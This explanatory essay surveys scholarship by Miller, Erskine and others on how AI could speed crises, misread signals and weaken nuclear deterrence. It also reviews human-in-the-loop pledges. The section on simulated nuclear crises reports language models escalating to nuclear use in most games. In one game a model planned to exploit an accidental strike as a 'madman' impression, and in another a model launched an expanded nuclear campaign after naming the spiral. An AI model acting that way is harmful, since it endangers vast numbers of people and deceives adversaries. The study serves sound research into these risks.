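# Steven E. Miller on AI, Crisis Escalation and Strategic Stability

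## Miller's work and the idea of crisis stability

Steven E. Miller is a political scientist at Harvard University who works on nuclear weapons, arms control and war. Since 2024 Miller and Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, have argued that artificial intelligence will soon shape governments' decisions to go to war. They fear that it could speed up crises, cause unintended escalation and weaken deterrence, the prevention of an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. They take their terms from a theory that strategists developed for nuclear weapons early in the Cold War. The theory's central idea is crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first.

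Miller directs the International Security Program at Harvard's Belfer Center and edits the quarterly journal *International Security*. Miller also helps lead Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom, according to *Steve Miller (USA)* (2025), a profile from Pugwash, the scientists' movement on whose council Miller sits. Miller previously worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and taught defense and arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Steven E. Miller*, Miller has edited or coedited more than two dozen books.

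### The project with Erskine

Miller's work on AI grew out of *Anticipating the Future of War*, a research project that Erskine led from 2022 to 2025 with funding from Australia's Department of Defence. Erskine and Miller convened the project's two workshops in Canberra, in June 2023 and July 2024, and participants presented their first policy ideas to Australian officials at a roundtable in July 2024. Erskine and Miller also edited two special issues, one of thirteen articles in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* in 2024 and one of fourteen in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* in January 2026. Their introduction to the first is *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, and their introduction to the second is *Computer says, “war”*.

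The two introductions concern the resort to force, meaning a state's decision to start a war or military intervention, whereas most writing on military AI concerns weapons and targeting. Erskine and Miller think AI could enter that decision through automated self-defense or decision-support systems. In automated self-defense, a government authorizes a system to detect and answer an attack without a human decision at that moment. Decision-support systems give human decision makers predictions, assessments or recommendations. Erskine and Miller stress that both need only existing technology. They call AI's direct influence on such decisions "imminent and inevitable" because AI already informs choices in courts, hospitals and aviation, intelligence agencies already use it, and states feel they must match their rivals. In the same article, they concede that the forecast remains speculative, which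 is hard to reconcile with "inevitable".

It is easy to credit Miller with more than Miller has written. Erskine and Miller both signed the two introductions, so the claims in them are joint, including those about nuclear weapons, the subject closest to Miller's own field. In 2025 the project also sent policy recommendations to the United Nations, after the General Assembly had asked for views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Erskine prepared that submission, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, which lists Miller as co-convenor of the workshops. None of its eighteen policy briefs is by Miller. Erskine's longer version for the Department of Defence, dated August 2025, credits the two in the same way on its title page, although the 2026 article cites both documents under the names of Erskine, Miller and the other participants.

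Miller appears to have published almost nothing on AI as a sole author, apart from one sentence and one footnote in a 2019 essay. No talk or interview on the subject is easy to find either. Miller's solo writing is about nuclear order, and two essays, from 2019 and 2020, explain the ideas about stability that the joint articles mostly use without explaining.

### Deterrence and two kinds of stability

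The earlier essay, Miller's *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?*, divides the nuclear age into three phases: unregulated competition until about 1970, managed rivalry until about 2000, and erosion since. Its account of deterrence begins with the strategist Bernard Brodie, who worked out its core logic in late 1945. No gain is worth suffering a devastating nuclear attack, so an aggressor who expects retaliation in kind will hold back. A government therefore needs nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and still retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability.

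Weapons that survive a first strike must also get through the enemy's defenses, a point that another strategist, Albert Wohlstetter, pressed in 1959. Missile defense sounds purely protective, but it worries nuclear planners because a first strike then needs to destroy only enough missiles for the defenses to stop the rest. When both sides are confident that their retaliatory weapons would survive and reach their targets, neither has a reason to use nuclear weapons first, and the result is mutual deterrence.

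Miller describes several pressures that drove the American and Soviet arsenals upward together. Extra weapons were insurance against a successful first strike. But each side also aimed at the other's weapons, so every new missile gave the rival another target and a reason to add warheads. Major systems took years to build, so planners had to guess what force they would face, and they tended to guess high. They also wanted more missiles to overwhelm possible future defenses. In Washington, looking inferior was politically damaging, whatever the strategic meaning of the numbers. By 1986 the two countries had more than seventy thousand nuclear weapons between them. Miller acknowledges in a note that critics such as Colin Gray gave more weight to domestic politics, bureaucracy and technology than to this cycle of action and reaction.

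Arms race stability means that neither side feels strongly driven to build more or new weapons. Rivals could in principle have this without crisis stability, or the reverse. Large, redundant arsenals, for example, may be wasteful and still make a first strike pointless. In practice the two kinds of instability reinforced each other, because the pace of innovation kept producing new scares about vulnerability. Bombers at bases within Soviet range looked exposed first, then missiles in hardened silos as accuracy improved, and then the command systems needed to order retaliation.

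"Strategic stability" usually means the two conditions together, but the term is less settled than its frequent use suggests. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to create this body of theory, wrote in 2013 that with so many nuclear relationships in the world, it was hard even to know how many meanings the term had. Miller quotes the remark at length and with evident sympathy.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

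In 1960, Schelling described "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which a small temptation to strike first grows as each side takes account of the other's fear. It can arise when two governments are in a confrontation that neither wants to turn into war, but each would suffer less by striking first than by being struck. If the first government thinks there is a small chance that the second will attack, it has a slight reason to strike first. The second government can follow this reasoning, so it has somewhat more cause to fear an attack and somewhat more reason to strike. The first government can follow that reasoning too, which gives it still more reason to strike.

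Neither government in the story is aggressive, and each may even know that the other would prefer peace. There is still a danger of war if one suspects that the other wrongly expects an attack, because a government that expects an attack has a motive to strike first. Reassurances do little to help, since a government planning a surprise attack would offer the same ones.

The argument requires both fear and an advantage in going first. Miller's answer to crisis instability is to remove that advantage with forces that would survive a surprise attack and guarantee unacceptable retaliation. A government that cannot disarm its rival gains nothing by shooting first, because the rival will still retaliate. A government whose own weapons will survive can wait to find out whether the alarm is real, so fear, even if it remains, is no longer a reason to fire.

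In Miller's account, the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, reinforced two concerns. The first was that governments had to learn to manage crises carefully, and "crisis management" became almost a field of its own. The second and more fundamental concern was the temptation to strike first. People close to the crisis have disagreed about why it ended well. Some credited President Kennedy's deft handling, while Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later said that it was "just luck". Much of the appeal of survivable forces, such as submarines that nobody can find, is that they still deter an attack when leaders are neither skilful nor lucky.

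Arms control was the other part of the remedy. Formal talks on strategic weapons began in November 1969. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each side to two defensive sites of no strategic importance, so that neither had to fear for its ability to retaliate. Verified limits on missile launchers replaced worst-case guesses with known numbers. The START II agreement of 1993, which never took effect, would have banned missiles with multiple warheads. Such a missile can destroy several targets and is itself an attractive target, so in a crisis its owner may feel pressed to use it before losing it.

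It is debatable how much of the Cold War's relative safety these measures explain. Many historians think arms control only formalized a levelling-off in arsenals that would have happened anyway, though Miller considers it plausible that the arsenals would have grown larger without limits. A footnote in the essay cites Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green's finding that nuclear forces, especially Soviet ones, may have been more vulnerable than most people realized at the time. If they are right, some of the period's stability depended on what leaders believed about their forces, and a change in belief could have upset it even if the weapons stayed the same.

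### A less bilateral order and the case of North Korea

The second essay, Miller's *A Nuclear World Transformed* (2020), appeared in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. In it, Miller considers how well ideas from a two-sided rivalry fit a world that is no longer two-sided, and he describes four changes since 1991.

China's rise has turned the central nuclear relationship into a triangle of the United States, Russia and China. Miller's example is the end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The dispute began with American complaints of Russian cheating, but the case for leaving came to include the missiles of China, which had never been a party. The second change is regional rivalry, such as that between India and Pakistan, which share a border and a history of war. Flight times between them are short, so warning would be minimal, and Pakistan's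 doctrine allows for first use of nuclear weapons. Regional rivalries are also linked to the triangle, because China responds to changes in American policy, India adjusts to China, and Pakistan adjusts to India. Miller grants that the Indian and Pakistani governments have so far kept their crises from escalating.

Nuclear terrorism, the third change, dominated American policy for years after the Soviet collapse and again after September 11, 2001, but it is the least relevant to crisis stability between states. The fourth change, technology, affects that stability a great deal. Conventional weapons can increasingly strike nuclear forces or the warning and command systems behind them, which blurs the line between conventional and nuclear war. Better surveillance and precision make it harder to trust that retaliatory forces would survive. Miller also lists cyber weapons, advanced drones, hypersonic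 delivery systems and space as new fields of competition. His essay does not mention AI, but Robert Legvold and Christopher Chyba's *Introduction* (2020), which opens the same issue, lists it beside cyber capabilities as a new frontier.

North Korea is the essay's fullest example of how a crisis could go wrong, and it illustrates nearly all of the abstract argument. The government fears an American attack, and Miller judges the fear genuine and possibly warranted. Its forces are vulnerable, so it risks losing them if it waits. Its doctrine calls for preemptive nuclear use when it believes an attack is coming. That belief would probably be based on poor information, because its early-warning systems lack sophistication and redundancy, and officers who fear punishment are unlikely to report or correct mistakes. The leadership could therefore mistake a false alarm for a real attack, and it would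 have strong reasons to act quickly.

The North Korean case differs from Schelling's in that the danger is lopsided, since North Korea has no hope of disarming the United States. Miller still criticizes Washington for policies that preserve the option of striking first, because they prolong the fear that makes a North Korean launch more likely. The textbook remedy would be to accept mutual deterrence, and perhaps even help establish it, but Miller doubts that North Korea could build a credible deterrent with so few weapons against so strong an opponent. The war scare of 2017, with its missile tests and threats of "fire and fury", ended without any shots being fired. The case thus shows a plausible route to nuclear use, but the likelihood of anyone taking it remains unknown.

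### Where AI enters

The 2019 essay lists artificial intelligence among five kinds of advance, along with surveillance, accuracy, lethality and cyber capabilities, that could make it much harder to trust that deterrent forces would survive an attack. Its footnote cites a 2018 paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the research organization RAND, who argued that even a modest improvement in piecing together data about an enemy's missiles might undermine a state's sense of security and, with it, crisis stability. Miller had connected AI to second-strike forces five years before the first joint article. In the 2026 article, Erskine and Miller write explicitly that AI could undermine leaders' confidence that their deterrent forces would survive, and that this could create incentives for preemption in a crisis.

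The rest of the joint argument is not directly connected to the essays in this way. The first of the four "complications" that Erskine and Miller expect from AI is that machines displace human judgment, which may lead to unintended escalation. They relate this to deterrence in general terms, and the 2026 article does not cite Schelling or Miller's own work on nuclear order in its text or notes. Treating a machine that misreads a situation as a new source of the fear Schelling described is an interpretation, though a natural one. Any comparison with North Korea, where the errors that worry Miller come from frightened subordinates and crude warning systems, is also an interpretation.

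## Faster decisions, misread signals and unintended escalation

Erskine and Miller shift their focus "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". International law makes the same distinction between fighting a war and starting one. Humanitarian law governs how states fight, while the United Nations Charter forbids them to resort to force, with a few exceptions such as self-defense.

An automated self-defense system could start a war by itself, for instance by responding to a cyberattack or through a clash between uncrewed vessels. Decision-support software is dangerous because of what it can lead a leader to believe. Early versions of such software may already exist. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power, and contractors working with American special forces, have tested software for predicting adversaries' attacks.

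### Inevitable or only likely

In 2024, Erskine and Miller called this development inevitable because AI was spreading through other fields and states were competing with each other. Their 2026 article adds a third reason, the military business of technology companies. In the last two months of 2024, Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to American defense and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir, Meta opened its Llama models to the same kind of customer, and OpenAI began working with the weapons maker Anduril on air defense. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, though it kept its ban on weapons. Google removed its own pledge against building AI for weapons in February 2025. Erskine and Miller conclude that using algorithms to inform deliberation over war has become part of a business model. They add that talking of a race with China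 helps the companies resist regulation.

All three grounds show strong pressure, but none shows that governments cannot resist it. The 2026 article contains a counterexample. Hardly anyone wants to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even though automated retaliation could in principle strengthen deterrence and rivals watch each other closely in this field. The company deals are also better evidence that companies supply the technology than that heads of government use it. Air defense is battlefield work, and software for planning operations may or may not reach a cabinet.

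"Likely" seems the right word for the use of AI in decision support, since AI already helps produce the intelligence that leaders read. There is weaker evidence that governments will give AI systems the authority to start hostilities, and they have better reasons to refuse.

### The argument in four steps

Erskine and Miller expect four "complications": the displacement of human judgment, automation bias (the tendency to accept a computer's output without adequate checking), opaque algorithms that make a war hard to justify, and disruption of the organizations and chains of command that decide on war. The displacement of human judgment is the one that leads to escalation, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

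1. Deterrence assumes human judgment. A government estimates whether its rival will fight on the assumption that people, with human fears, resolve and forbearance, will make the choice.
2. Machines respond faster than people and may misread signals, including signals of a wish to de-escalate.
3. As the exchange speeds up, people lose the time to intervene.
4. Conflicts therefore escalate in cases where people would have held back.

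Erskine and Miller think the danger is greatest in automated self-defense. They also see it in decision support, because leaders may defer to a recommendation or have no time to question it.

Deterrence theory does make the assumption in step 1. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, begins with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's argument that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because anyone can easily work out what a nuclear war would do to them. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* goes further and argues that existing theories of deterrence do not apply once AI and autonomous systems spread.

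That looks too strong, because the theory never relied on restraint alone. Schelling also saw an advantage in limiting one's own options, since a threat is easier to believe when the side making it cannot back out. An automatic response is a threat of that kind. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automation may have made nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. Automation could therefore strengthen deterrence against a deliberate attack while making a false alarm more dangerous.

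### A warning shot between machines

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, wrote a scenario for the project that shows how steps 2 and 3 could work. Two states, A and B, each build autonomous underwater vehicles, and neither tests them against another country's uncrewed craft. A's vehicles detect B's just outside A's territorial sea. They move closer and use active sonar to learn about B's weapons and electronic signatures. B's vehicles are trained to jam any hostile sonar, and they do so. A's vehicles are trained to treat jamming as hostile, and they fire warning shots near its source. B's vehicles defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they sink A's vehicles with missiles.

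A human captain might have recognized the warning shot as a request to stop, but B's vehicles detect only that something has fired. Nothing malfunctions, and each rule looks defensible by itself. Zatsepina would call this inadvertent escalation, in which systems work as their designers intended but still misinterpret a signal. Accidental escalation comes from a fault or mishap, as in another of Deeks's scenarios, where A's vehicles mistake two of B's warships on a lawful passage for an imminent attack and sink them. The distinction matters because better engineering should reduce faults, but no amount of testing by one state alone will reveal how its craft will interact with a rival's.

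Breaking Defense (2024) reported that both the United States and China planned to fill the Pacific with uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. It also described a tabletop wargame by two American research centers, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, which led to a call for Washington to take the lead on rules for avoiding collisions and escalation between such craft.

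Erskine and Miller present Deeks's scenarios as cases of unintended escalation "leading to war". The warning-shot scenario, however, ends with some sunken machines and no deaths. People have no time to stop the exchange, but both governments would still have time to decide how to respond. They might let the matter drop, though that could be hard because, as Deeks warns in a brief for Erskine's policy report, adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Nuclear deterrence also tends to leave room for small clashes like this one, even as it prevents large wars. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025) argues that AI makes such clashes more dangerous by shortening the time for decisions.

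Deeks focuses on legal responsibility. She concludes that both states probably acted unreasonably, because an encounter that might have seemed a freak event in 2015 is now foreseeable. She proposes testing such systems against simulated adversaries before deployment and raising the threshold at which they respond.

### What happened in a wargame

Erskine and Miller base their claims about speed and signals on a 2020 RAND report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. One of the eight, Osonde Osoba, later took part in the Canberra project. The report includes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia, in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea have all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. A December 2020 account published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the main moves.

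China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses in fully autonomous mode, while China only watched. China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port on its AI's instructions, a move in which the American side could see no point. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. China also shot down autonomous anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory, but the American side said it would have considered attacking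 Chinese carriers next.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but confusion is easier to see than speed in this sequence of moves. Japan and the United States had time to decide that China's behavior had become unacceptable before they sank the submarine. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation account attributes the escalation to the obscure purposes of the AI-directed moves and to the low psychological threshold for attacking an uncrewed craft. In the most striking misreading, people failed to understand a machine, the reverse of the misreading in step 2. RAND thinks machines will probably be worse at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation, but it lists this among the implications for deterrence, not the insights from the game.

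The wargame also suggests that automation does not always interfere with signaling and can itself be a signal. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve.

RAND's main lesson was that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, roughly the Japanese and American arrangement. The risk was highest on the Chinese side, where machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. But the safer arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting while China chose when to escalate. A government might well conclude that it should automate more to regain the initiative, so the pressure to match rivals could push states toward the riskier arrangement.

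The report dealt with conventional conflict, and RAND called it exploratory. In 2020 neither China nor the United States had deployed such systems at scale, so the players had to imagine how the systems would behave.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

By 2026 researchers could use actual AI systems as players. Payne, of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

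In every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three rungs higher and informed only the model that had chosen the original action.

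At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated its already extreme choices. No model picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

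The accidents come closest to testing how machines handle a misleading signal. They affected 86 percent of the games, and an opponent could not tell them from deliberate attacks. The side that knew it was an accident sometimes planned to exploit the mistake instead of correcting it. In one rationale, Gemini proposed using the "madman" impression its accident had created to secure its territorial gains.

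The models differed too much to support a general claim that machines escalate. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2's game against itself ran for the full 40 turns without a nuclear strike. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time to the other models, which learned that they could safely put pressure on it. In games with a deadline, it won 75 percent of the time and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 marks tactical nuclear use and 1,000 all-out war.

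The deadline was a final turn after which a loss would stand. It did not give the models less time to think, so the deadline effect is not evidence about compressed decision time. Instead, the models faced the prospect of certain defeat, which also tempts human leaders to gamble. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully isolate their effect.

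A bigger problem is that the rules reward escalation. The side that escalates more in a turn gains territory in proportion to the difference, and enough territory wins the game outright. Mutual destruction occurs only if both sides choose all-out war in the same turn. A model that struck alone could therefore win, whereas a real nuclear power would have to expect retaliation from surviving forces, which is much of what is supposed to deter a strike.

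Payne grants that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. He also expected newer models to replace these three soon, and they have. The study had no human players, so it cannot show, as step 4 asserts, that people would have held back under the same rules. No state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but Payne points out that the record contains only crises that ended without nuclear use, so human restraint may look stronger than it is. Zatsepina adds that governments may still be keeping other close calls secret.

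### Escalation without a machine in charge

The political scientist James Johnson reaches a similar conclusion, but his argument does not depend on machines making decisions. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), he writes that inadvertent escalation happens when one side crosses a threshold that it considers harmless but the other considers significant. Barry Posen, a scholar of military strategy, identified three causes during the Cold War: the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make another less safe; the confusion of war; and offensive military doctrine. Johnson argues that AI makes all three worse.

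In Johnson's account, a state may strengthen its conventional forces for defense, and a nuclear-armed rival may see this as a threat to its deterrent. The rival responds aggressively, and the first state, unaware that it caused alarm, sees this response as unprovoked hostility. AI speeds up each round and leaves less time for de-escalation. It may also create new steps and shortcuts between a skirmish and nuclear war, so that two governments disagree about how far the conflict has escalated.

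This version is more robust than Erskine and Miller's because it still works if governments never delegate a decision to software. It also gives AI the smaller role of worsening old dangers. That fits another RAND study, done for the US Air Force, which found that individual technologies are typically "an enabler, not a prime cause" of deterrence failure. According to the study, the risk is greatest where several technologies together aggravate the classic causes of such failure, a situation that may emerge over the next two decades.

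Zatsepina questions a different assumption, that both sides mean the same thing by deterrence. Western theory mostly treats deterrence as a threat that a state hopes never to carry out. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" is a continuous activity in peace and war that can include using force to keep an opponent from doing strategic damage. A Western system might therefore classify a limited Russian strike meant as a warning as the opening of a larger attack. Zatsepina expects AI to amplify such differences, because designers build their own doctrine into fast systems whose workings are hard to inspect.

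The mismatch is well documented, but the idea that AI would amplify it is conjecture. Zatsepina says the article is conceptual and makes no empirical claim about AI in Russia's nuclear decision making. Human analysts trained in one doctrine also misread the other, and a system trained on Russian sources might even alert them to the difference. Zatsepina does establish that a machine could interpret signals exactly as its owners trained it to and still misinterpret the adversary.

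### Recognizing an adversary's fear

While the others warn of dangers, Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, two international relations scholars in the same project, argue that AI could encourage "security dilemma sensibility". A leader with this sensibility recognizes that an adversary may be acting out of fear, and that the leader's own actions may have helped cause it. In their brief in Erskine's policy report, Holmes and Wheeler argue that AI could help by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts overlook. They develop the idea through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack.

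Holmes and Wheeler's proposal leaves decisions with people, and they warn that heavy reliance on AI could displace the face-to-face contact that builds trust. In an earlier article, Johnson argues that decision-support tools will be destabilizing when they substitute for human empathy and intuition. Holmes and Wheeler want a tool that supplements those qualities, so their proposal conflicts with Johnson's argument less than it seems to.

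Zatsepina doubts that AI will stabilize nuclear relations, because proposals for using it that way depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. This objection is strong against shared systems for verifying arms control, but weaker against the kind of tool Holmes and Wheeler discuss, which a government could consult privately without its adversary's cooperation. Zatsepina's more damaging objection is that the records of past nuclear crises are incomplete, so a system trained on them may give biased advice without anyone knowing what is missing.

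Another difficulty is that recognizing an adversary's fear did not reliably produce restraint in the King's College games. In one game, Claude identified a spiral in which each side mistook the other's defensive preparations for a coming first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then launched an expanded nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would look weak to every rival. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, and a human leader given the same analysis might have acted differently. But while empathy can correct a mistaken belief about an adversary's motives, it does not remove the advantage of striking first, on which Schelling's reciprocal fear depends.

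## Why a human in the loop may not be enough

The language models in Payne's games could launch nuclear weapons without human approval. Erskine and Miller think real governments have all but ruled this out, writing that full automation of nuclear use "seems to have died a rapid death". They worry more about cases where a person makes the decision but software supplies most of what that person knows.

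### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This means that no such action happens unless a person orders it. Washington repeated the promise in October 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024). The United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the joint paper does not mention AI.

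In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on military AI produced another pledge, a nonbinding Blueprint for Action that calls human control over nuclear use "especially crucial". Erskine and Miller count 61 supporting states, while Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, counts 63. China and India were not among them. In November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

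These promises vary in scope. The American pledge covers informing the president, which could include intelligence analysis. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision itself, so a government could hand all the analysis to AI and still keep its word. States also do not share definitions of "human in the loop" and "human control", according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

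Since then governments have repeated the principle in looser terms and resisted efforts to make it more demanding. In a white paper of November 2025, China returned to an older formula about human control of "relevant weapon systems", which does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Four days later, the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole and urged nuclear states to publish doctrines that put this into practice. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine votes against, and RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

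These votes are poor evidence that anyone wants automated launch, since Britain, France and the United States had already promised the opposite. The nuclear states probably just did not want other countries to set rules for their command systems. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the American delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general for a similar reason, seeing it as a step toward "a global governance regime".

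At the 2026 NPT review conference, proposals for human control of nuclear command at first had unusually broad support (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). Negotiators then dropped the language, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts (InDepthNews, 2026), and the conference ended without an agreed document. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans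 in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Russia's Perimeter system is also hard to reconcile with the apparent consensus. The Soviet Union deployed it in the mid-1980s to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. According to most accounts, which are based largely on interviews with former Soviet officials, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command failed, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

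Perimeter was meant to be stabilizing, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. By these accounts, it also keeps a human in the loop. But the officers in the bunker would get almost all their information from the system, and they would be acting on a decision that the leadership had partly made in advance. Their involvement would satisfy most of the pledges, even though they would exercise very little judgment.

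### Advice on starting a war

Outside the nuclear field, Erskine and Miller find "a conspicuous blind spot" in regulation. International talks on military AI deal mostly with weapons, and rarely with systems that might advise a government to start a war. The American-led Political Declaration of 2023, which 51 countries had signed by that November, treats military AI almost entirely as a matter of weapons and the law on how to fight. Its February draft contained a sentence on human control of nuclear use that is missing from the final version.

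Erskine and Miller offer several explanations. Decision-support software does not look like a weapon, and much of it also has civilian uses. Governments deliberate about war in secret and guard their right to do so. The danger is still partly hypothetical. Erskine and Miller see some progress in the Seoul blueprint. It mentions miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, and refers to the UN Charter as well as the laws of war.

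Their complaint is largely right, and progress has been slow even on weapons. In November 2026, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in an agreement that CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described as watered down, after opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, is broad enough to cover a decision for war, but it calls only for human involvement, which decision support includes by definition.

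It is much less clear what a better rule would look like. Erskine and Miller want regulation to address the "cognitive pipeline" through which leaders come to see a threat, and they suggest that it might cover technology companies. Compliance would be hard to verify. Cold War arms control worked partly because each side could count the other's launchers, but inspectors have no similar way to check what software a cabinet consulted before a meeting.

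### Who is in the loop, and what they can know

Erskine and Miller ask which humans are in the loop, whether they understand it, whether they can control it, and whether there is only one loop. They find it obvious that the first question matters "in the era of Putin and Trump". In the United States the president alone can order nuclear use, and no pledge covers the president's knowledge or temperament. This problem predates AI, but it shows that requiring a human in the loop guarantees little about that person's judgment.

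The president is also only the last of many people involved. Shanahan describes a nuclear decision as the end of a long process of monitoring, planning and consultation, and says the US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred systems for nuclear command. If software replaced the analysts and watch officers in that process, a president could keep full formal authority but lose most of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

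It is hard to say what a person would need to know to understand the loop. A machine-learning system finds statistical patterns in its training data and stores them in a very large set of numbers. It may rate an attack as likely without producing an explanation that a person could check. Critics call this opacity. Erskine and Miller quote the scholars Leins and Kaspersen, who argue that no single human can understand and oversee complex AI systems.

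This objection to AI is too general, because no president understands a radar network either. Leaders rely on staff who do, and on the equipment's record. Shanahan's more specific concern is that decision makers may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. For instance, an analyst might use a language model for routine work, and the result could pass unlabeled into a larger assessment. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which seems modest and practical.

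Writers disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought indirect use was almost certain. A year later Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put it there. Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether practice changed that quickly or the two writers define direct use differently.

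Human control may fail even when the leader knows a machine is involved. Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice or miss a danger it did not flag. SIPRI (2025) warns that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision maker toward acting. Kimball expects algorithms to give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out the more creative solutions.

### What an alarm is worth

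An example with made-up figures shows why it is dangerous to defer even to an accurate machine. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way at a given moment. A warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks, and when there is no attack it raises a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time.

In a million such moments there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. In the other 999,900 moments it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of some 1,099 alarms would be real:

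P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

An alarm therefore means about a 9 percent chance of attack, although a leader told that the system was "99 percent accurate" might think an attack was almost certain. The probability depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If the leader already puts the chance at 1 in 100, as might happen in a bad crisis, the same alarm means about a 91 percent chance of attack. Fear of the adversary can thus add as much to an alarm's credibility as the system's accuracy does.

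A better system would help, but its quality is hard to establish. Operators can measure false alarms in peacetime, when every alarm is false, though the rate may change in a crisis as forces start to move. They cannot measure how reliably the system would detect a nuclear attack because nobody has data from a real one. Developers would have to train the system on simulations, and the Arms Control Association warns that it might then learn warning signs that mean nothing in practice.

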